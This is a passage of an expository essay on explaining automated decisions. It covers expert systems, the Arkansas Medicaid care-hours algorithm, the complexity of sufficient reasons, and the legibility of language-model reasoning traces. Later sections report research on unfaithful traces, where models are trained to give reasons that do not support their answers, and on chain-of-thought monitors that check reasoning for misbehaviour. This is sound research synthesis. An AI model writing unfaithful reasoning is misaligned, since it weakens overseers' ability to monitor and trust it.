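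His remedy was NEOMYCIN, a reorganised version of MYCIN. It kept the medical facts in a hierarchy of diseases, with labels such as "unusual causes", and kept the strategy in general meta-rules. One meta-rule, which came after the one for common causes, was to pursue any unusual causes. For bacterial meningitis, the program used the label to look up the unusual organisms that can cause the disease. The same meta-rule worked for other diseases, so a student had to learn it only once.

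Building NEOMYCIN took many hours of consultation with MYCIN's original authors, because the purpose of their rules was hard to recover from the rules alone. Even in NEOMYCIN, the order of some meta-rules still contained unstated choices, and the biological reasons for the medical rules were still missing. In a later abstract of the 1993 notes, Clancey became more modest about such reasons, describing them as accounts written after the fact that help people interpret and improve a rule but do not prove it correct.

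Clancey based his argument on a close reading of MYCIN's rules and on the difficulty of teaching from them. He did not compare how well students understood the two programs, so his paper doesn't measure how much NEOMYCIN helped. It does show that a complete and faithful replay can leave out knowledge that people need, since the knowledge about tetracycline and about strategy was not in the record.

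### XCON and the cost of change

MYCIN's problems arose when people tried to reuse a set of rules for a new purpose. The computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) had trouble even when the purpose stayed the same. Its expert system XCON worked out how to configure the computers DEC sold. DEC kept changing its products, so the rules had to keep changing too.

*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that after seven years XCON had 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. That is around 60 rules a week. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder and harder to change. Its good results were therefore weak evidence that DEC's staff could predict the effect of the next edit.

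Checking every pair of rules would fail because the rules change too quickly. A set of 6,200 rules has about 19.2 million pairs. If half the rules change in a year, roughly three quarters of the pairs contain at least one changed rule, so most of the previous year's checking would be out of date.

DEC responded by developing RIME, a new language for writing rules, and began to rewrite XCON in it. Because no single person could keep up with everything the rules had to cover, the company worked on ways to divide them into modules, so that each maintainer could specialise in part of the product range. If 6,200 rules fell into 62 groups of 100, and rules interacted only within their own group, the number of pairs to check would drop from 19.2 million to about 307,000. Real groups have to exchange some information, so the actual saving would be smaller.

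While DEC was still writing the version in RIME, Soloway and colleagues assessed whether it would be easier to maintain. Their figures for XCON describe the problem well, but an assessment that early cannot show whether the new version stayed manageable after several more years of edits by different people. Bench-Capon and Coenen later remarked that researchers had done surprisingly little work on maintaining such systems.

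### Home care in Arkansas

In January 2016, Arkansas began using a set of rules to decide how much home care some elderly and disabled people would receive through Medicaid, the US public health programme for people on low incomes. Nurses had previously made this decision. *ARChoices*, by Legal Aid of Arkansas, explains that a nurse still asked each person more than 280 questions, but a computer program then sorted the person into one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours. Legal Aid was a party to the dispute, because it represented people who had lost hours.

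The program used a system called Resource Utilization Groups. *Comparing the case-mix of frail older people at home* describes the home-care version, which uses more than 60 assessment items and has seven categories, ranked from rehabilitation at the top to reduced physical function at the bottom. The rehabilitation category requires at least two hours of occupational therapy or physiotherapy in the past week, according to *Signs of Inequality?*. The lower-ranked category for clinically complex care covers people with needs such as dialysis or chemotherapy. Scores for everyday tasks, such as eating or using the toilet, also affected the result. For some people in Arkansas, scoring three instead of four on a single item meant dozens fewer hours of care a month.

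A ranked list like this can produce odd results that no single rule mentions, even if the ranking looks sensible. *Resource Utilization Groups in transitional home care* measured how much paid care people in each group received in programmes for patients going home from hospital. People in the highest clinically complex group received 1.68 times the overall average, while those in the three rehabilitation groups received only 1.03 to 1.21 times the average, although their category ranks higher. If a state set its hours in proportion to these figures, a person in that clinically complex group who started physiotherapy could move up the list and lose more than a quarter of their care. Arkansas chose its own hours, so this calculation does not show that it happened there.

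Ethel Jacobs, who was about 90 and had Alzheimer's disease, faced a cut from 46 hours a week to 35. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, faced a cut from 56 to 32, as Andy Davis reported in *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*. Both cuts were put on hold while they appealed. A state review in May 2016 found that 47% of the people in the programme, about 4,000, had lost hours.

Ledgerwood and Jacobs sued, and the case went to trial that October on behalf of Jacobs. Officials who ran the programme testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew nobody in their department who could explain it. The founder of the grouping system then worked through a client's assessment and got a result that differed from the state software's. The discrepancy led to the discovery that the software's supplier had not properly accounted for diabetes and cerebral palsy. Hundreds of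 people had received too few hours as a result, according to The Markup's *Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?* (2020).

The supplier admitted that it had coded cerebral palsy incorrectly. For diabetes, it had used a version of the algorithm that left the condition out. New York used the same version, and the system's founder later disputed that the omission was an error. Even if it was not, Arkansas officials did not know they were using that version.

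In *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas rejected Jacobs's claims about a lack of ascertainable standards. It ruled in her favour on notice, finding that the state had not given her an adequate written explanation for cutting her hours. A programme can therefore have definite rules and still leave people unable to find out why their hours were cut.

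The state's published rules had not revealed the faults, partly because they contained too little information. In May 2018, a state court ruled that the official notice of the new rule had not described the nature and significance of the change in method, as the Arkansas Department of Human Services acknowledges in *Court Ordered Information*. Four days later, more than two years after the program came into use, the state filed a rule entitled "Resource Utilization Groups (RUGS) Overview", which appears in the State of Arkansas' *Arkansas Administrative Rules*.

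Publishing more detail would not have been enough, however. The cerebral palsy mistake was in the supplier's code, so even a perfect description of the intended rules would not have revealed it. Someone had to work out a real case from the intended rules and compare the answer with the software's. Officials who could not explain the algorithm could not do that. A wrong answer also did not stand out, because thousands of other people were losing hours under the new method at the same time.

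Legislators approved the rules in September 2018 after disabled people testified that the algorithm had left them with too little care (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care*). The state soon planned to replace the groups with an estimate of the minutes of help each person needed with tasks such as dressing, eating and bathing (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *Agencies late to get Medicaid proposals*). A sum of minutes is easier to check than a ranked list of groups because a person can see which task accounts for a reduction. But the minutes may still be inadequate, and officials may still misapply the rules. In 2023, Arkansas agreed to pay $460,000 to settle another lawsuit over cuts to home care, and to make changes to prevent improper cuts (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case*, 2023).

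## Why a short explanation can be hard to compute

Someone who has lost care hours or been refused a loan usually wants to know which few facts decided her case. She can't always learn this from a log of the rules that applied. Under the three benefit rules in their original order (age, income, disability), a 50-year-old who earns 40,000 and is not disabled gets nothing. The log shows that the income rule applied. She would have got nothing even with a lower income, because the only remaining rule covers disabled people, but the log could lead her to think otherwise. Being 65 or younger and earning over 30,000 is enough to guarantee this result, and so is being 65 or younger and not disabled.

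### Sufficient reasons

Computer scientists call each of these pairs a *sufficient reason*. Suppose a model *f* gives the answer *f*(*x*) on an input *x*. A set of facts *S* about *x* is a sufficient reason for that answer if *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*) for every possible input *z* that shares those facts. The answer stays the same whatever the other facts are. The whole input is always a sufficient reason, so researchers look for small ones.

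"Small" can mean two things, as Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, explain. A reason is *irreducible* if it stops being sufficient when any fact is removed. It is *smallest* if no other sufficient reason has fewer facts. The following rules, adapted from an example by Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, show the difference:

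1. Refuse if the applicant has missed payments and has no job.
2. Grant if the applicant has never been bankrupt.
3. Refuse everyone else.

Suppose an unemployed applicant has missed payments and was once bankrupt. Rule 1 applies because she is unemployed and has missed payments. Those two facts form an irreducible reason, since neither guarantees a refusal alone. But her bankruptcy alone does guarantee a refusal, because it rules out the only way to get a loan. A program that started with the two facts in rule 1 and tried removing each one would never find this smaller reason.

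Trying every set of facts soon becomes impractical, since 40 facts form about a trillion sets. Complexity theorists classify problems by how the computing time grows with the size of the input in the worst case:

- A problem is in *P* if an algorithm can solve it in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as *n*² or *n*³.
- A yes-or-no problem is *NP-complete* if a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, and a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for all other problems whose solutions are quick to check (the class *NP*).
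- The next level of the hierarchy, Σ₂ᵖ, contains the problems that would be in NP if a computer could get instant answers to NP questions.

Theorists strongly believe that each level contains harder problems than the one before, but nobody has proved it. The hardness results below depend on beliefs like this one.

### Unnecessary tests in decision trees

Suppose a bank grants a loan if the applicant has a job (x₁) and savings (x₂), or owns a home (x₃) and has no debts (x₄). The formula, (x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄), comes from *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020). The paper's decision tree starts with x₁. If an applicant has a job, no savings, a home and no debts (1, 0, 1, 1), the tree tests all four variables before granting the loan. But x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 1 are enough to grant it, so the visible path is twice as long as the reason.

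We can find the reason by listing every path that ends in a refusal, along with the facts about this applicant that rule it out:

| Path to a refusal | Facts that rule it out |
|---|---|
| No job, no home | Job; home |
| No job, home, debts | Job; no debts |
| Job, no savings, no home | Home |
| Job, no savings, home, debts | No debts |

A sufficient reason must contain at least one fact from each row. The last two rows require the home and the absence of debts, and those two facts also cover the first two rows.

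Removing any of the tree's tests would make some answers wrong, so the tree is not badly built. With more pairs of conditions, a path can test all *n* variables when two would be enough. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) proved a stronger result for a benefit that goes to anyone who meets at least one of *m* conditions. Whatever order a tree tests the conditions in, someone who meets only the last one goes through *m* tests, although that one fact is enough to explain the approval. Someone who meets none of the conditions also goes through *m* tests, but explaining the refusal requires all *m* facts.

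In the 2020 paper, Izza and colleagues measured how common unnecessary tests are by training trees on 80 public datasets with two programs, Interpretable AI and ITI. On average, at least one test was unnecessary on 32.1% of the paths in Interpretable AI's trees, which they limited to six levels, and on 46.9% of the paths in ITI's trees, which were usually deeper. On a lending dataset, 69% of the 254 paths in ITI's tree had unnecessary tests, which made up about a quarter of the tests on those paths.

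Some paths shrank much more. In the 2022 paper, Izza and colleagues reduced a path of length 40, in a tree for a thyroid dataset, to reasons of five or six facts. Part of that reduction may come from repeated tests of the same measurement, which lengthen the path but count only once in the reason. They also examined 24 example trees from textbooks and research papers, and each had at least one path with an unnecessary test.

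Removing these tests is easy. The algorithm takes the facts on a path one at a time, treats each as unknown, and searches the tree for a path that leads to a different answer and is consistent with the remaining facts. If it finds one, it keeps the fact. Otherwise, it removes the fact. The running time is at most proportional to the number of nodes in the tree times the number of features. On average, removing the unnecessary tests took 0.06 seconds per tree for Interpretable AI and 0.29 for ITI.

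This works because adding facts to a sufficient reason never makes it insufficient. If the algorithm has to put a fact back, that fact will still be necessary after others are removed, so one pass is enough. The result is irreducible, but trying the facts in a different order might have produced a smaller reason.

### Linear models, decision diagrams and neural networks

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares three kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs and outputs: decision diagrams, linear models and neural networks. The decision diagrams are like decision trees whose branches can rejoin. The linear models add up weighted inputs and answer yes if the total reaches a threshold. The neural networks have several layers of such sums and replace negative numbers with zero between layers.

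| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most *k* inputs change the answer? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most *k* facts? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this set of facts a sufficient reason? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| If some inputs are unknown, how many ways of filling them in give a yes? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

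For coNP-complete problems, a computer can quickly check a proposed counterexample. #P-complete problems require counting solutions, and theorists think they are even harder.

The first three questions are easy to answer for a linear model because we can rank the facts by score. Suppose a bank gives five points for a job, three for savings, two for a guarantor and one for a long-standing address, and requires seven points. An applicant who has all four gets 11. We can find her smallest sufficient reason by adding the largest scores until they reach seven. Her job and savings give eight, so those two facts are enough without the others. We can find the smallest change that would lose her the loan by removing the largest score first. Without the job she has six points, which is too few.

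Ranking doesn't help us count how many combinations of answers reach seven points. With four questions we can list all 16 combinations, but the number doubles with every extra question. A decision diagram makes counting easy, because a computer can start at the final answers and add up the possibilities back to the first question. For linear models, an efficient algorithm can also approximate the count. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can do this for neural networks.

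Finding the smallest reason is hard even for an ordinary decision tree. In the table of refusal paths, it means choosing the fewest facts that cover every row. This is easy with four rows, but with thousands of overlapping rows, picking a fact that looks good at first can lead to a larger set than necessary. For neural networks, even checking a proposed set is hard, because some untested combination of the other inputs might change the answer.

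Barceló and colleagues treat a type of model as more interpretable if questions about it are easier to compute. By that standard, decision diagrams are more interpretable than neural networks on every question, and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks on all but the last question, where the two tie. Neither linear models nor decision diagrams are more interpretable overall. The researchers do not claim that this is the right definition of interpretability, which most people associate with human understanding.

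Small changes to a model can also make a short explanation harder to compute. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) considers models that classify a case by looking at the most similar known cases. With yes-or-no inputs, finding the smallest reason for a classification is NP-complete if the model copies the label of the closest case. If it takes a majority vote among the closest three, the problem moves up to Σ₂ᵖ.

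### Lists of rules

Ignatiev and Marques-Silva proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can find even an irreducible reason for a decision made by an ordered list of rules, unless P = NP.

The difficulty arises because a rule applies only if none of the earlier ones do. If a list has 1,000 rules that each refuse some applicants, followed by a rule that grants a loan to everyone else, a loan is possible only if an applicant can avoid all 1,000 refusals. Deciding whether such an applicant can exist is a version of *satisfiability*, the standard NP-complete problem. Checking whether two facts guarantee a refusal is also hard, because we have to be sure that no combination of the other facts avoids all the refusals.

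Each path in a decision tree contains all the conditions for reaching its answer, so an algorithm can check the paths one by one. But some short decision lists have no small tree that gives the same answers, so an algorithm that is fast relative to the size of the tree may still take a long time.

Ignatiev and Marques-Silva showed that sets of rules are hard to explain even when the rules are unordered. Suppose one rule grants loans to homeowners with jobs and another grants them to homeowners without jobs. Owning a home is then a sufficient reason for a loan, although each rule also has a condition about employment. Such combinations can be difficult to find when there are many rules.

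In their experiments, finding reasons took much less time than the worst case would suggest. They trained 360 lists on 72 datasets, with between 6 and 2,055 rules per list, and translated the search for reasons into logical formulas. The largest formula had almost four million clauses. They used a *SAT solver*, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. On a laptop, it found every irreducible reason for every case in the data within the 30-minute limit per list.

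The theorem therefore means that no algorithm is fast for every possible rulebook (unless P = NP), not that the bank's rulebook is impossible to explain. The solver may do well because real lists don't contain the worst combinations. But a learning program produced these lists, so we can't be sure that a rulebook written by many people over several years would be as easy to explain.

### Reasons that usually hold

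A strict sufficient reason has to preserve the answer for every combination of the other facts, including unlikely ones such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience, so it can be very long. Many researchers therefore study *probabilistic* reasons, which only have to preserve the answer with a probability of, say, at least 95%.

Allowing exceptions makes the search harder, partly because adding a fact to an explanation can lower the probability of the outcome being explained. Suppose a bank grants every loan unless the applicant has defaulted before and has no guarantor. If half of all applicants have defaulted, and half have guarantors independently of that, a random applicant has a 75% chance of success. Now take a successful applicant who has defaulted but has a guarantor. If we know only that she has defaulted, her chance falls to 50%. If we also know that she has a guarantor,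 it rises to 100%.

Adding a fact can make a probabilistic reason worse. Removing facts one at a time is therefore unreliable, because two facts can sometimes be removed together when neither can be removed alone. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proves that even irreducible probabilistic reasons are hard to find for decision trees, although some restricted kinds of tree are easier.

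Finding a reason that is only roughly the smallest is also hard. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) shows that it is NP-hard to distinguish cases where a tree's answer has a very small and very reliable reason from cases where every moderately reliable reason includes almost all the inputs.

In 2026, Bassan and colleagues reported more encouraging results for explaining a model's overall behaviour. They looked for a set of features that predicts the model's answers well on average over many cases. Adding a feature never makes the set predict worse on average, so removing features one at a time works again. This method finds an irreducible set in polynomial time for decision trees. It also does so for any model, including a neural network, if the average is taken over a fixed dataset.

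Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, object that a dataset with many features covers only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so this method may miss important interactions. Their algorithm instead generates its own inputs to test the model. With high probability, it finds a set of at most *k* features that is within a chosen error ε of the best. The bound on its running time depends on (*ck*/ε)ᵏ, where *c* is the largest number of values a feature can have. For yes-or-no features and an error of 0.1, that expression is about 41 million when *k* is 4 but about 4 × 10¹⁷ when *k* is 8, so the guarantee is most useful for small sets.

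These methods are more useful to an auditor than to an applicant. An auditor who finds that income and debts predict 95% of a bank's loan decisions has learned a lot about its policy. But an applicant whose refusal is among the other 5% still doesn't know why she didn't get the loan.

### When a short reason doesn't help

A reason can be correct and short without being informative. In an example from the 2022 paper by Izza and colleagues, a tree reached its answer by testing features 1, 2 and 4, but features 3 and 5 were also an irreducible reason for that answer. Izza and colleagues thought the second set offered "little insight" into the path, and preferred the reason made up of features 2 and 4. Even a reason drawn from the path does not explain why the rules exist, and MYCIN's rule about tetracycline had the same problem.

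A short reason can also take a long time to check. To confirm that two facts are sufficient, the applicant has to check that they rule out every path to a refusal, or trust the program that checked for her.

An applicant may find it more useful to know what would have to change for the answer to be different. In their experiments with lists, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva also computed the irreducible sets of facts that could change the answer if they took other values. These sets averaged at most 2.8 facts on any list, while sufficient reasons averaged up to 15.8. But there were usually more of these sets than sufficient reasons, so an applicant might have several short sets to choose from, including some with facts she can't change, such as her age.

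## Long reasoning written by language models

A computer can find a sufficient reason for a loan decision by searching the bank's rules or the branches of its decision tree. A language model's written reasoning is ordinary prose, sometimes thousands of words long, with no list of rules or branches to search. Anyone who wants to know how the model reached its answer has to follow the prose itself.

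### How a model comes to write its reasoning

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes how likely each possible token is to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write out its working, or *chain of thought*, before it answers.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why the working helps. While the model computes a token, information passes up through a fixed number of layers and can't go back down. If a problem takes more steps than those layers can perform, the model has to write some of its reasoning into the text as intermediate results, which the bottom layer can use when the model computes the next token. People can usually understand this reasoning because the model first learned to write from human text, but the model's design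 doesn't guarantee that.

Developers then train the model by rewarding correct answers. The model attempts a problem many times, a program compares each final answer with the right one, and training makes the text that led to right answers more likely. Because the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, an attempt that reaches the answer in three clear sentences gets the same reward as one that gets there after two wrong turns and four checks of the same sum. Repeated checks may even lead to more reward on average, if they sometimes catch a mistake.

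In earlier training methods, nearly all the feedback came from text that people had written or judged, which kept the models' language close to ordinary English. Korbak and colleagues warn that this influence may fade as developers use more computing power for training that rewards answers. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) examined whether the written reasoning affects the answer and whether an outside checker can reach the same answer from it. Rewarding answers alone did not ensure either property, but adding rewards for both improved them without making the answers less accurate.

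### What makes a trace hard to follow

Suppose a bank limits an applicant's total loan repayments to 30% of her take-home pay. She takes home 2,400 a month and already repays 270 a month on a loan that ends in four months. She now asks for 6,000, to repay over a year without interest. A reasoning model might write something like this invented trace:

| Step | Text | What the reader has to deal with |
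|---|---|---|
| 1 | The cap is 30% of take-home pay, so 720. | |
| 2 | 6,000 over 12 months is 500 a month. | Step 10 needs this number |
| 3 | 500 is under 720, so grant. | A wrong conclusion |
| 4 | Wait, she already repays 270, and the cap covers all her loans. | Reversal of step 3 |
| 5 | Maybe the new loan could start when the old one ends. | Start of a branch |
| 6 | Then only the 500 counts, which is fine. | True only within the branch |
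| 7 | But she wants the money now, so drop that. | The model abandons the branch |
| 8 | Check the cap again: 30% of 2,400 is 720. | Repetition of step 1 |
| 9 | Room = C − E = 450. | Shorthand that the model never defined |
| 10 | N > room. | More shorthand, and a distant dependency on step 2 |
| 11 | Refuse. | |

Two sentences would be enough: "She can repay 720 a month and already repays 270, which leaves 450. The new loan costs 500, so refuse it." The longer version is still manageable because the reader can see all eleven steps at once. In a 300-step trace, the reader might have to look back through several pages to find out what N stands for, and might use a number from a branch that the model later dropped.

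*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, who tried to find the errors in a trace. Four said they couldn't connect conclusions to their premises when the model corrected itself or branched off. Three complained about the length or the lack of a summary. Some began their search with the model's plan and others with its key assumptions, while one looked for mistakes in the repetitive passages. Repetition can therefore be a useful sign that the model had trouble, even though it makes the trace longer. Nine people are too few to show how common each difficulty is.

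People are also bad at identifying which earlier sentences led a model to write a later one. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, took traces that two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, had written for school maths problems. They deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write a chosen later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they concluded that it depended on the deleted one. They then showed 80 people four earlier sentences and asked which one's removal would change the later sentence. People chose correctly 29% of the time, when random guessing would give 25%, and taking longer over a question didn't help. They scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's traces but only 21% on Qwen-3's.

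One question concerned a man who runs 60-metre sprints, and the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right choice was an earlier remark about breaking the problem down step by step, because without it the model went on to something else. The earlier sentence that gives the distance is an obvious choice, but deleting it made no difference, presumably because the problem also gave the distance.

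The test therefore measures what prompted the model's next sentence, which may differ from what supports its conclusion. In the loan trace, deleting step 1 might change nothing because step 8 repeats it, but the conclusion still depends on the cap. Someone who only wants to check the argument doesn't need to know what prompted each sentence, so the low scores matter more to someone who wants to explain why the model behaved as it did. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* with AI judges, which could only partly tell from the text which steps had made a right answer more likely.

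### Can a weaker model take over?

The most detailed comparison of reasoning models so far uses small AI models instead of people as readers. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 open models working on problems from maths competitions, graduate-level science and the logic puzzles in law school entrance exams. They left out commercial models such as GPT-5, whose developers provide only summaries of the reasoning.

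They measured how economical each trace was in three ways:

- **Length** is the number of tokens or sentences.
- **Redundancy** is the share of sentences that nearly repeat an earlier one. A program turns each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If the similarity between two lists is above 0.85, the later sentence counts as a repeat.
- **Backtracking** is the number of steps at which the model revises or abandons an approach, as counted by another AI model. People who checked 60 traces ranked them in much the same order as that model, but often disagreed with its exact counts.

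A trace containing only "the answer is 5" would do very well on all three measures, though it explains nothing. Roytburg and colleagues therefore added a measure called *transfer utility*. They gave a weak model the problem and the first part of a trace that had reached the right answer, then had the model finish the solution. They repeated this, extending the part by about 2% of the trace each time, and averaged the weak model's accuracy over all the lengths. The weak models were Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B (about one billion).

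In the loan trace, one of the 11 steps is a repeat, so redundancy is 9%. The trace has two reversals, at steps 4 and 7. A weak model that sees only the first three steps will probably grant the loan. If it answers correctly from step 4 onwards, it is right at 8 of the 11 points, so transfer utility is 73%.

A second-order version of the measure shows how evenly the helpful information is spread through the traces. If *h*(*x*) is the share of traces in which the weak model first succeeds at point *x*, evenness is −Σ *h*(*x*) log *h*(*x*), divided by the logarithm of the number of points. It is 100% if first successes are equally common at every point, and 0% if they all occur at a single point.

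The table ranks the models by transfer utility. The figures are averages over the three sets of problems.

| Model | Own accuracy | Tokens | Redundancy | Reversals | Transfer utility | Evenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 4,312 | 31% | 3.2 | 61% | 72% |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 5,716 | 18% | 2.0 | 60% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 4,767 | 22% | 2.3 | 57% | 68% |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 3,783 | 16% | 5.5 | 53% | 71% |
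| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 3,372 | 24% | 5.1 | 48% | 71% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 3,747 | 33% | 5.5 | 48% | 68% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 686 | 10% | 0.8 | 45% | 90% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 696 | 11% | 1.0 | 44% | 90% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 2,141 | 8% | 3.0 | 44% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 3,099 | 23% | 5.2 | 43% | 74% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 1,462 | 7% | 1.8 | 43% | 78% |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 960 | 14% | 1.4 | 42% | 86% |

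No model ranked in the top three on every measure. The four models with the highest transfer utility wrote long traces, while the two Gemma models wrote short, direct ones that helped the weak models less.

In the paper, more accurate models tended to rank lower for transfer utility, but the rank correlation was only −0.39, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. The abstract goes further, stating that the most accurate and most efficient models rank lowest. That is true of GPT-OSS-120B, which was the most accurate and came eleventh, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were close behind the leaders in accuracy and came first and third. Part of the negative correlation may come from the 8,192-token limit on each response. OpenReasoning-32B used 6,816 tokens on average for the science questions and got only 29% of them right, so it may often have reached the limit before finishing.

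Some traces state the answer early, and the weak model can then copy it. When Roytburg and colleagues excluded partial traces that already contained the answer, Kimi-K2-Thinking fell from first to sixth in maths and from second to ninth in science. OpenReasoning-32B came first on all three sets of problems.

Transfer utility also gave some indication of how well a weak model could check a trace. Roytburg and colleagues planted mistakes in maths traces and asked Phi-3-Mini whether each trace was correct. When the traces came from models with higher transfer utility, a larger share of those Phi-3-Mini flagged were wrong (a rank correlation of 0.90). On the science questions, this relationship disappeared once they took trace length into account. A likely reason is that a weak model can redo a sum but can't work out a chemistry fact it doesn't know. People have the same problem when a trace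 relies on facts from outside their field.

Roytburg and colleagues did not test human readers, and they acknowledge that people may find different traces legible than models do. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) uses a stricter version of the test, in which the reading model must predict the answer from a cut-off trace without seeing the problem. Even this test would not show whether a person could follow the trace, because a small model can use thousands of tokens in seconds, while a person would read them slowly and might get bored.

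### Traces that people prefer

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, trained four small models on different kinds of reasoning trace to see which kind most improved the models' answers, then had 100 people rate the traces. The models answered questions about overlapping periods of time. One question listed a man's jobs and asked where else he worked while he was at Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966. The answer was the History Museum of Armenia, where he worked from 1964 to 1975.

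The researchers used DeepSeek-R1's own traces, summaries of them, explanations that another model wrote afterwards, and short traces that a program generated by rule. The rule-made traces identified how the periods overlapped and quoted the relevant fact. Each person saw five examples of one kind and rated them from 1 to 5:

| Kind of trace | Could follow each step | Consistent with the facts | Mental demand | Frustration |
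|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's own | 3.46 | 3.34 | 4.65 | 4.58 |
| Summaries | 4.54 | 4.24 | 2.87 | 2.04 |
| Explanations | 4.28 | 4.29 | 2.92 | 2.42 |
| Rule-made | 4.84 | 4.84 | 2.31 | 2.42 |

DeepSeek-R1's traces were the best training material for three of the four small models, but people found them the hardest to follow. The rule-generated traces got the highest clarity ratings but were among the worst for training. A developer who chooses traces only for their effect on accuracy may therefore get a model whose reasoning people dislike reading.

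The gap may be unusually large here because each question needed only one or two facts, so two sentences could explain the answer and anything longer looked like clutter. A hard maths problem may have no two-sentence explanation. The participants also only rated the traces, and nobody checked whether they understood them. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) cites one experiment in which people gave higher ratings but performed no better, and another in which highlighting parts of the reasoning could make wrong answers more persuasive.

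A clear trace can also be unfaithful. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), a longer paper on the same project, deliberately trained some models on wrong traces paired with right answers. When one of these models was asked about the man's jobs, its trace gave his work for the Royal Air Force College Cranwell in February 1959 as the fact needed to answer. The model then correctly answered "History Museum of Armenia". The trace is easy to read, but it doesn't support the answer.

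Even tests of readability can mix up clarity and correctness. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes a reasoning model with a trillion parameters, used an AI judge to compare how comprehensible different traces were. The judge considered whether each step followed from the last, whether the trace made the dependencies between steps explicit, and whether it was free of false statements. The last criterion is about correctness, so a clear trace with an obvious mistake would lose marks for comprehensibility.

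### Gibberish and private shorthand

Some traces are hard to read because the words themselves make little sense. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, had the AI model GPT-4o score traces for illegibility, with higher scores meaning less legible text. DeepSeek-R1's traces on hard science questions averaged 4.30, and many were complete gibberish.

A researcher who writes as nostalgebraist suspected a technical fault, and repeated the experiment in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*. DeepSeek-R1 is an open model that many companies run on their own computers. Jose's requests had gone to a company called Targon, so nostalgebraist used another, Novita:

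| | Targon (Jose) | Novita (nostalgebraist) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.30 | 2.28 |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 37% | 41% |
| Incorrect answers | 40% | 29% |

The model was clearer and more accurate on Novita's computers than on Targon's, which suggests Targon had set it up badly. There was no longer an official DeepSeek version to compare them with. Jose replied that the argument was convincing and that some of the paper's claims lacked good evidence. GPT-4o had also given bad scores to some traces that were legible but hard to follow. Jose still thought illegible text might help a model somewhat, even if clearer text would help more.

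In a forum discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, one commenter quotes a stranger example, the phrase "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. The commenter thinks an efficient code would be unlikely to repeat a word, and that the model's language instead drifted because nothing in its training rewarded a humanlike style. Another comment compares such reasoning to a person's private notes. If it is like notes, researchers could learn to read it by studying enough examples, but if the language drifted, some of the words may have no meaning. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes the difficulty of reproducing this behaviour in open models, which leaves outside researchers with little material for deciding between the two explanations.

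### When a longer trace is better

A longer trace can also contain more of what a reader needs. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) separates three reasons why a reader may fail to predict from a trace what a model will do. The trace may leave out the relevant information, it may present the information in a way that is hard to understand, or the reader may draw the wrong conclusion from a clear trace. Writing more can solve the first problem but make the second worse.

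This trade-off matters because the main reader of a trace is often a *monitor*, an automated system that checks the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. It also reports that replacing a larger model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at greater length can match the larger model's ability and make the reasoning easier to monitor, but uses more computing power. Roytburg and colleagues similarly found a rank correlation of 0.68 between the length of traces and their transfer utility.

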